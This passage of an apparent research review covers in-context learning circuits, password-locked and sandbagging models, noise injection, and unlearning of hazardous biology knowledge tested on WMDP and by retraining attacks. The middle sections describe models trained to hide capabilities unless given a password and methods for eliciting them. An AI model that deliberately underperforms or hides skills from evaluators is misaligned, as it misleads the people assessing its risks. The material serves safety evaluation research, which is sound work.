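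That reversal has since appeared in new models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer with about 3 billion parameters. Another started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third ran a block of eight layers twice for each input. In all three, disabling function-vector heads did more damage to performance on tasks with examples than disabling induction heads did, while the opposite was true for the difference in loss.

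On both measures, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues disabled 9% of heads, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model. Similar data and a similar amount of computation therefore did not guarantee that the models would rely equally on a mechanism.

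The looped model also improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary one, although it predicted worse at both. This is possible because the score is the early loss minus the late loss. For example, a hypothetical model whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 scores 0.4, while one whose loss falls from 3.3 to 2.8 scores 0.5.

Disabling a large model's induction heads would reduce in-context learning as measured by the difference in loss, but the model might still learn antonyms from ten examples almost as well as before. Someone who checked only the difference in loss would miss this. Dangerous-capability tests can also group different tasks under one name. For example, answering virology questions and finding errors in laboratory protocols both count as evidence of biological skill. If the two tasks rely on different mechanisms, training that lowers one score may not change the other,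 so evaluators would have to measure both.

### When a circuit forms and when it matters

In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and kept rising throughout training. Someone watching at step 1,000 could reasonably have credited induction heads with the improvement, and may have been right at that point. But in the larger models, once fully trained, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy on these tasks no more than disabling random heads did.

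Olsson and colleagues had allowed for this and considered their case stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, because the score can stay flat while the mechanism behind it changes. The loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues, so keeping the same gap between it and the loss at token 500 may require a new mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Many eventual function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Learning induction may help heads develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, but that doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Function-vector heads may also still perform induction along with something else. In that case, those with low induction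 scores should matter less, but disabling them did substantial damage.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that masks selected tokens to discourage copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. It still learned abstract tasks from examples, without the usual abrupt change in loss. This counts against the idea that models must first become good at induction-style copying, but copying could still play a smaller role because the model retained some ability to do it.

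An early mechanism can also last. In Kapl and colleagues' grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. In their image classification experiments, however, in-context learning appeared early and then declined. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and another image for the model to label. Because each kind of image always had the same label, a model could either use the examples or remember the labels.

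Both methods give the right answer on the training task, so Kapl and colleagues tested them separately. To test learning from examples, they used new kinds of image and reassigned the labels in every sequence. To test memory, they left the relevant kind of image out of the examples. Accuracy on the first test gradually fell as accuracy on the second rose. An evaluator who used only questions like those in training would have missed the change.

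Developers who hope to control a capability by tracking a circuit they found at an early checkpoint therefore need to repeat the ablation on the finished model, and again after any further training.

### Opposing heads

Learning a task from examples may combine several abilities. From a prompt of labelled film reviews, a model could learn that every answer is "positive" or "negative" without learning which reviews get which label. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes these two abilities, recognising the possible labels and learning how to assign them, to different attention heads.

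The distinction between copying and function vectors is not always sharp either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts that teach a model to add 1 to every sum, so that 2 + 2 gives 5. The heads involved are arranged much like an induction circuit, but they pass on the function "add 1" instead of a token, and each head supplies a different part of that function.

Function-vector heads can also have opposing effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) showed three Pythia models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the two digits summed to more than 7. The models then had to label a fifth pair. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two families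 of rules.

In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, disabling the eight supporting heads reduced the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25. Disabling the six suppressing heads increased it by 0.29, and disabling all fourteen left it almost unchanged. A researcher who only disabled all fourteen together might have concluded that the heads played no part in the task. On the other family of rules, disabling both groups lowered the average advantage by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

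The intact models were poor at the task. Removing the suppressing heads raised Pythia-410M's score from 54.6% to 61.4% on the first family, where guessing would give 50%. The gain still means the intact model's score understated what the rest of the network could do. Wang also found that one group of suppressing heads supported the right answer on an antonym task, so deleting heads that suppress one capability could damage another.

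## Password-locked models: a capability present but not shown

When Wang disabled the suppressing heads in Pythia-410M, the model's score rose, but nobody had known in advance how high it could go. Anyone who tests elicitation methods has the same difficulty, because if a model still fails after their best attempts, they can't tell whether the methods missed the skill or the model never had it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained models to solve problems well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password.

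### How researchers lock a model

To lock a model, researchers collect good answers to a set of problems from a strong model and poor answers from a weak one. They then fine-tune a single model on two kinds of example:

(x, weak(x)) and (password + x + password, strong(x)),

where x is a problem and weak(x) and strong(x) are the two answers to it. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop other odd sentences from working, Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the examples with poor answers.

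The password doesn't help solve the problem, so a higher score with it shows that the model already has the skill. The score with the password is the target for elicitation, and the score without it is the starting point. The researchers mainly used four tasks and measured how many correct demonstrations it took to unlock the model.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations needed |
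|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the skill |
| Solving maths problems | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | Often one for most of the skill |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | A few for a large gain, but never the full skill |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred for most of the skill |

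On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more because each demonstration is just a letter, which contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

Demonstrations from one area also unlocked skills in others. A model trained on one category of maths problem recovered its skill in the other categories, and maths demonstrations could improve coding in a model locked on both. This worked even when each area had its own password, although results for multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

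### Where elicitation failed

When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password, however many answers they trained on. The researchers point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for biological and cyber risks, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The shortfall in explaining code errors was also due to the demonstrations, because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well even though they were correct. It got very close to its full score when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned from.

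Testers without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In one version, the locked model attempts 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and they repeat this 50 times. All 64 answers can be correct if the model gets 10% of the problems right, but at 1% only about six would be, and the researchers would be training it on 58 wrong answers. This method recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors, but did worse in maths, where a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever found a correct solution.

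In a toy task with small transformers, unlocking a model took two to four times as much data when the lock had been there from the start of training as when it was added by later fine-tuning. A few demonstrations were still enough, but the result suggests that experiments with locks added afterwards somewhat understate how hard elicitation would be if the hiding arose during the main training.

Developers or models might also hide a capability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by locking two versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about ten times larger than those above. One version, Cedar, did badly on a range of tests without its password. The other, Oak, did badly only on a set of hacking puzzles.

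Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task unlocked both models. Demonstrations of a different task worked only on Cedar, whose score on the hacking puzzles rose by 17 percentage points after training on a single science question. Oak's score on those puzzles did not improve after training on coding or reasoning tasks. Training the two models to stop refusing harmful requests also did not help, although Taylor and colleagues note that others, including Hofstätter and colleagues, had succeeded with similar training on data closer to the test.

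Oak is the more worrying case for dangerous capabilities. Testers can easily write a correct answer to a school maths problem, but they may lack a correct demonstration of a new attack on a computer network or not want to produce one. They would then have to hope that training on harmless tasks carries over, which did not happen with Oak.

### Revealing a skill or creating one

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a good score afterwards might come from a skill the model already had or from one it has just acquired. Researchers can check whether a locked model already had the skill by using the password. Most models have no password, so testers need other evidence.

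A single solution to a geometry problem cannot contain the algebra needed for thousands of other problems, so if training on it raises accuracy on all of them, most of what the model needs must already be in its weights. Transfer between subjects supports the same conclusion, as does a result that surprised Greenblatt and colleagues. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised its score. Those answers were mostly poor, so the training probably disrupted the lock rather than teaching the model to do better.

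Testers can also avoid the question by leaving the weights unchanged. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers wrote the beginning of a locked model's answer, which partly recovered the skill without training. But the opening must not give away part of the solution.

A small amount of training can still add to a model's abilities. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The password may not have fully unlocked the model, or the demonstration may also have taught it to use its tools properly. Taylor and colleagues also trained on the demonstration many times and kept the version that did best on the test, which favours high scores.

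Models with no lock improved as well. Training on one demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points, and training on a demonstration of a coding task raised it by the same amount. The coding example can hardly have taught the model to solve the reasoning problems, so the model probably already had some skill that it was failing to use for an ordinary reason, such as a poor answer format. A large gain from little training is therefore evidence of a hidden skill, but not of a lock.

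In noughts and crosses, most of the models scored nearly 100% after seeing a single won game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that game. In the terms used for dispositions, this is a mimic, because the models score well without having much skill. A tester could detect it by changing how the opponent plays.

### Comparison with a model that never had the skill

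A better test compares the model with a control model that never had the skill. If fine-tuning creates the skill, both models should learn it at about the same rate, but if fine-tuning reveals it, the model that once had the skill should improve faster.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models that write children's stories. They taught the models to include plot twists on request and then fine-tuned them not to. They then trained the models to write twists again, along with a control model whose original training data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, according to an automatic classifier, for the control and two models that started from the same score.

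| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once wrote twists, larger learning rate in deletion | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Once wrote twists, smaller learning rate in deletion | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned to write twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before retraining, a tester who looked only at the stories could not have told the three models apart. The difference appeared within 30 steps and was gone by 3,000, so a tester who retrains a model for too long would miss it. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of stories out of 16, so the samples may have been that small. If they were, the counts at 30 steps are nine and seven stories against five, a difference that could easily be chance. But Jain and colleagues tried six versions of the deletion, and all six models wrote more twists than the control after both 30 and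 300 steps.

Faster learning shows that something useful survived, though not necessarily the whole skill. The first two models might have kept only general information about how a plot can change direction and relearned the rest. An evaluator of a commercial model would also struggle to find a control, which would have to be a similar model trained without the relevant material.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

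If fine-tuning usually leaves old circuits in place, a skill that returns quickly is more likely to be an old one. Jain and colleagues tested this in networks trained to count several letters in a string, mainly a's. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. A network could get every training example right by counting the a's and adding 1. On a string with four a's and nine b's, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 9.

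The networks did seem to learn this shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability to count a's and damaged the new behaviour, at least when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate. A linear probe could also often read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition a "wrapper" around the old capability. A network with a wrapper relearned to count a's in about 3,000 steps, while a network that had never learned to count them needed 4,500.

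Larger learning rates could change more than the wrapper. In some networks they reduced what the probe could recover, and in a network built by hand to count a's, they could shift attention away from the a's. The finding that fine-tuning leaves capabilities in place therefore depends on how hard someone trains the model, and a developer trying to destroy a skill might train much harder than these researchers did.

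Fine-tuning can also improve a circuit that is already in use. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. Given a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task. Some heads locate the right object in the text, and others fetch it.

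They then looked for the same 72 heads in two models that other training had made better at arithmetic. This arithmetic training had also made the models better at tracking objects.

| Model | Whole model | The original 72 heads, other heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Goat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B, fine-tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The 72 heads did better in the fine-tuned models than in the original, so fine-tuning had improved the old circuit. It had also added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

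The researchers also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while the models processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This doesn't show that Llama-7B could already have scored 82% on its own, because the copied values came from a model with better weights. Fine-tuning neither uncovered a hidden skill here nor built one from nothing, so an evaluator could not accurately describe the skill as either "revealed" or "created". Prakash and colleagues studied one task in one family of models, and say that more tasks and models are needed to learn whether this result is typical.

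### Random noise in the weights

Demonstrations always carry some information about the task, so they always leave some doubt about what the model learned from them. Random noise carries none. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to models' weights and tested them again. They repeated this at 100 strengths of noise with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

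improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

A model that rises from 10% to 50% has a ratio of 5, and one that never improves has a ratio of 1. The researchers expected noise to damage ordinary models, but in locked models they expected it to sometimes disable the lock before doing much damage to the skill it hides.

In a locked DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the ratio on school maths problems was 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it. In a locked Mistral model of the same size, the ratio on questions about hazardous knowledge was 3.12 without the password and 1.01 with it. Picking the best of 500 noisy copies adds only about 9 bits of information about the test, since 2⁹ is 512. That is far too little to encode the answers to a long test, so the noise must have exposed something already in the weights.

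The ratio can exaggerate how much skill was hidden. If a model reliably picks wrong answers on a test with four options, noise that made it guess at random could raise its score from 5% to 25%, a ratio of 5, without drawing on any knowledge. But in three models, Tice and colleagues found that trying more samples of random noise raised the score to near the model's normal level, which guessing would not explain.

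The effect was much weaker in Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the lock lowered the score and 1.04 on tasks where the models performed well. A score of 50% would rise to 54.7% in the first case and 51.9% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied so much from task to task that a single ratio is weak evidence of whether a model is locked. Noise also often raised scores when the password was present.

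The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Cedar and Oak are much larger, and their makers were trying to defeat detection. Tice and colleagues had warned that the method works only if noise disrupts the lock more than the skill, which is less likely for difficult tasks that require many correct steps. A large rise in the score is good evidence that the original score was too low, but the lack of a rise is little evidence that it was accurate.

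### Does a locked model have the capability?

A lock, like a trained refusal, is part of the model, so the dispute over intrinsic masks applies to it. Clarke could say that the lock masks a disposition to solve problems when asked, while Choi would say that the model is disposed to solve them only when the prompt contains the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical prompts for the task. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt gets it to do well, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt that tells a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not. A locked model therefore possesses its capability without exhibiting it to anyone who lacks the password.

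Harding and Sharadin would also count the capability as present, because they treat the password as one of the background conditions under which a model might succeed. But their method of discarding answers where the model was not trying would not help a tester without the password. Unlike a model that refuses, a locked model attempts every question and does badly, as a weaker model would. Its answers change when the tester changes the numbers in a problem, so they count as real attempts and the model looks incapable.

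The definitions conflict over a model with no password. Suppose developers train a capable model to imitate weak answers to every prompt, and training it on one demonstration would restore its skill. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model lacks the capability because no prompt brings it out. They acknowledge that their definition leaves out skills that only someone able to fine-tune the model could use. Jain and colleagues define a capability by what a linear probe can read from some layer of the network, so by their definition the model may still have it. Their definition can also be too broad because, as Barez and colleagues caution, a network can contain information without using it.

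The risk depends on what access people have. Nobody can use the skill if the developers let people send prompts but not change the weights, but anyone with one good demonstration can use it if the developers publish the weights.

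## Hazardous biology knowledge: lower scores without removal

Retraining can undo a refusal or a lock, so removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights would give much better protection. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability or a body of knowledge from a finished model. Researchers usually judge it by how far a test score falls, and they take a lower score as evidence of removal. Several groups have checked this for hazardous biology and mostly found that lower scores did not mean the knowledge had been removed.

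### What a WMDP score stands for

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions written by experts, of which 1,520 concern biology, 2,225 computer security and 412 chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

A public test on how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the experts asked about knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous kind, a component of it, or close to it. For example, they asked about reverse genetics, the general technique of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, instead of how to make a particular deadly virus. To check this substitution, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before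 and after unlearning. Scores on the public questions are therefore a fair guide to scores on the withheld ones, but this doesn't show that either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. But they do not conclude that a model with a high score is dangerous, because it may be unable to put its facts together in the right order.

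### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Experimental evidence also suggests that high scores on biology tests can overstate how much a model helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

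| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Neither the difference in the main outcome nor the difference in cell growing among all participants (P = 0.059) was statistically significant. The difference in cell growing was significant among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because people who drop out may differ from people who stay. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

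The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. They later pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The evidence therefore counts against a very large benefit to novices from those models but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

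Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that beat experts on tests helped novices so little. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

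In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, the trial measured a person together with a model, whereas WMDP measures the model alone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish the worst case. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or about newer models with specialised tools. For novices, though, a model's biology score may exaggerate both the danger before unlearning and the benefit of lowering the score.

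### Unlearning by disrupting activations

Li and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, CUT, that changes a model's activations when it reads hazardous text. They first compute a direction v by subtracting the activations for a prompt such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from those for the same prompt with "novice". They then train the model on two kinds of text. If h_old(x) stands for the original model's activations on a text x in one layer, and h_new(x) for those of the model in training, the quantities to minimise are

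forget loss = |h_new(x) − (h_old(x) + c·v)|², for hazardous texts,

retain loss = |h_new(x) − h_old(x)|², for ordinary texts,

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The number c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much weight to put on keeping everything else unchanged. For biology, the hazardous texts were research papers and the ordinary texts came from Wikipedia. A related method, RMU, which later studies also credit to Li and colleagues, pushes the activations in a random direction instead.

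The scores changed as Li and colleagues intended.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

The small drop in general-knowledge accuracy is an average over many subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology and computer security questions fell sharply, so the method also suppressed harmless knowledge related to the hazardous knowledge it targeted.

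To test whether the knowledge was gone, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models. The probes picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that CUT does more than mask the knowledge. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They acknowledged that CUT does not stop people from retraining an open model to restore the knowledge.

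The probe result is weaker evidence of removal than it seems, because a probe reads activations and CUT's training disrupts them. The weights may still hold knowledge that the probe can no longer read from the activations. CUT also changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so anything stored in the other layers is untouched. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes fail on models unlearned with RMU, although other researchers have extracted hazardous information from such models with carefully written prompts.

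### Testing with facts the model was not retaught

Deeb and Roger define removal without mentioning the model's answers. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. In symbols, U removes the answer Y from the weights θ if and only if

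I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition concerns a categorical property, the values of the weights, so a model that merely stops giving the answer does not meet it.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They make the model unlearn a set of facts that cannot be guessed from one another, then retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If it answers the test questions correctly, the retraining cannot have taught it those answers, so they must still have been in the weights. This deals with the doubt about whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or creates one, at least for isolated facts.

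They express the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

If the original model gets 70% of the test questions right and the unlearned one gets 63%, the rate is 90%. The rate is unlikely to be near zero on a test with four options per question, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get 25% right by guessing, which is a rate of 36% in this example.

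Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model to make the hazardous text less likely, and training it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, including a version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% as long as the unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. In a test on the dates of historical events, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge they meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

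Deeb and Roger supported this interpretation with random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on four fifths of them and scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth, so learning some birthdays hardly helped with the others. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew unlearning had hidden the birthdays without removing them. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Retraining raised it to 83%.

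The first check is imperfect for biology because facts about viruses are more closely related than random birthdays, so retraining a model on some of them might actually teach it others. Deeb and Roger reduced this problem by removing WMDP questions that shared information or tested skills.

In a further experiment, they taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Unlearning therefore seems to work better on facts learned recently in a short round of training. Researchers who test an unlearning method by teaching a model invented facts and then erasing them may overestimate how well it would work on knowledge from the main training.

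The test can show that knowledge remains, but it cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining the model on some might not bring back the rest. The test also does not work for skills, because it requires items that reveal nothing about one another, and someone who practises half of a set of programming problems gets better at the other half. The same is probably true of finding errors in laboratory protocols, a skill closer to what a would-be attacker needs than a list of facts.

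### Retraining against eight unlearning methods

Deeb and Roger's results might have depended on the methods they chose. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore compared eight methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. They tried to recover the biology knowledge with five kinds of attack on the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

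They first rated how well each method had worked before any attack:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25).

A score of 1 means perfect unlearning on this measure, with the model reduced to guessing on WMDP and no general ability lost. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on conversation. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

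The table shows biology accuracy for four of the eight methods, with the conversation score in the last column.

| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
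| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of every method that preserved general ability. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps and 128 examples to do this, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the training texts were biology papers that may have contained answers to some of the questions, a problem that Deeb and Roger's design avoids. But 128 examples can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have come from the weights.

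TAR resisted much better, but its model could barely hold a conversation. Damaging a model's general abilities is an easy way to make it harmless, so the result doesn't show that developers can remove biology knowledge while keeping the model useful.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. When AISI staff tried attacks that the rest of the team had not seen, fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. Even if a model's weights will stay private, its developer can therefore fine-tune it to get a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for this is limited, because all 65 models were versions of a single small model.

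New methods have lowered the initial score further. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method leaves Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B with lower WMDP scores in biology and computer security than RMU does, and slightly higher MMLU scores. It measures forgetting by accuracy on the WMDP questions, which is weak evidence of how much knowledge remains. In the table above, for example, ELM had the lowest biology score before the attacks and the highest after them.

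### Matched outputs, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether these methods failed because they suppressed the answers too crudely, and whether it would work better to make the model respond exactly as if it had never learned the subject.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. The second model, which they call the oracle, shows how a model behaves if it never learns Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' probabilities were almost identical. Finally, they trained both models on Korean.

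The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle did. Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random weights to match the oracle in the same way, and it learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The advantage therefore came from something left in the weights of the formerly bilingual model, not from the matching itself. The results were similar when the models had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

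The three models behaved almost identically on this kind of text, so a tester who read only their answers could not have predicted which would relearn quickly. Lee and colleagues matched the outputs only on samples of text, so an unusual prompt might still have revealed differences between the models.

Whether the formerly bilingual model still has its Korean ability depends on the definition of capability, as it does for a locked model that has no password. Either way, someone with Korean text can restore the skill with far less training than a model that never had it would need.

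The experiment with the random-weight network also suggested a better way to unlearn. Developers already make smaller models by distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. If they first suppress a capability and then distil the result into a fresh network, the new network learns only what the old one's outputs reveal. Lee and colleagues found that networks made this way relearned the capability much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. In some cases they were almost as slow as a model trained without the unwanted material.

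Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. Their formula for the damaged weights is

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise.

α ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which leaves only noise. Larger values made the finished model slower to relearn the skill, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest, the method made the model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% as much computation.

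Those results come from languages and arithmetic in small models. For hazardous biology and computer security, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, and shrank its weights by a quarter without adding noise. The treated models relearned WMDP more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. However, the treatment lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods balanced general ability and resistance to relearning about as well. The researchers think the repair was too brief, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. Developers with more data and computing power may do better, but the experiment doesn't show that they would.

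### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Distillation rebuilds much of the network to get rid of one body of knowledge. It would be cheaper to find the weights that hold the knowledge and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way of looking for them called causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching:

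1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the noisy run, restore the saved activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the first run and 0.001 in the second. If restoring activations in some layers raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect would be (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 51%. A large effect suggests that those layers supply the fact.

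Meng and colleagues then used an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one MLP block to replace a fact with a false one. ROME worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, which roughly matched the tracing results. Ordinary fine-tuning could also rewrite facts in GPT-J, but it made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects.

That match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked 652 facts in GPT-J one by one. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing finds that particular fact. They measured success as

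rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

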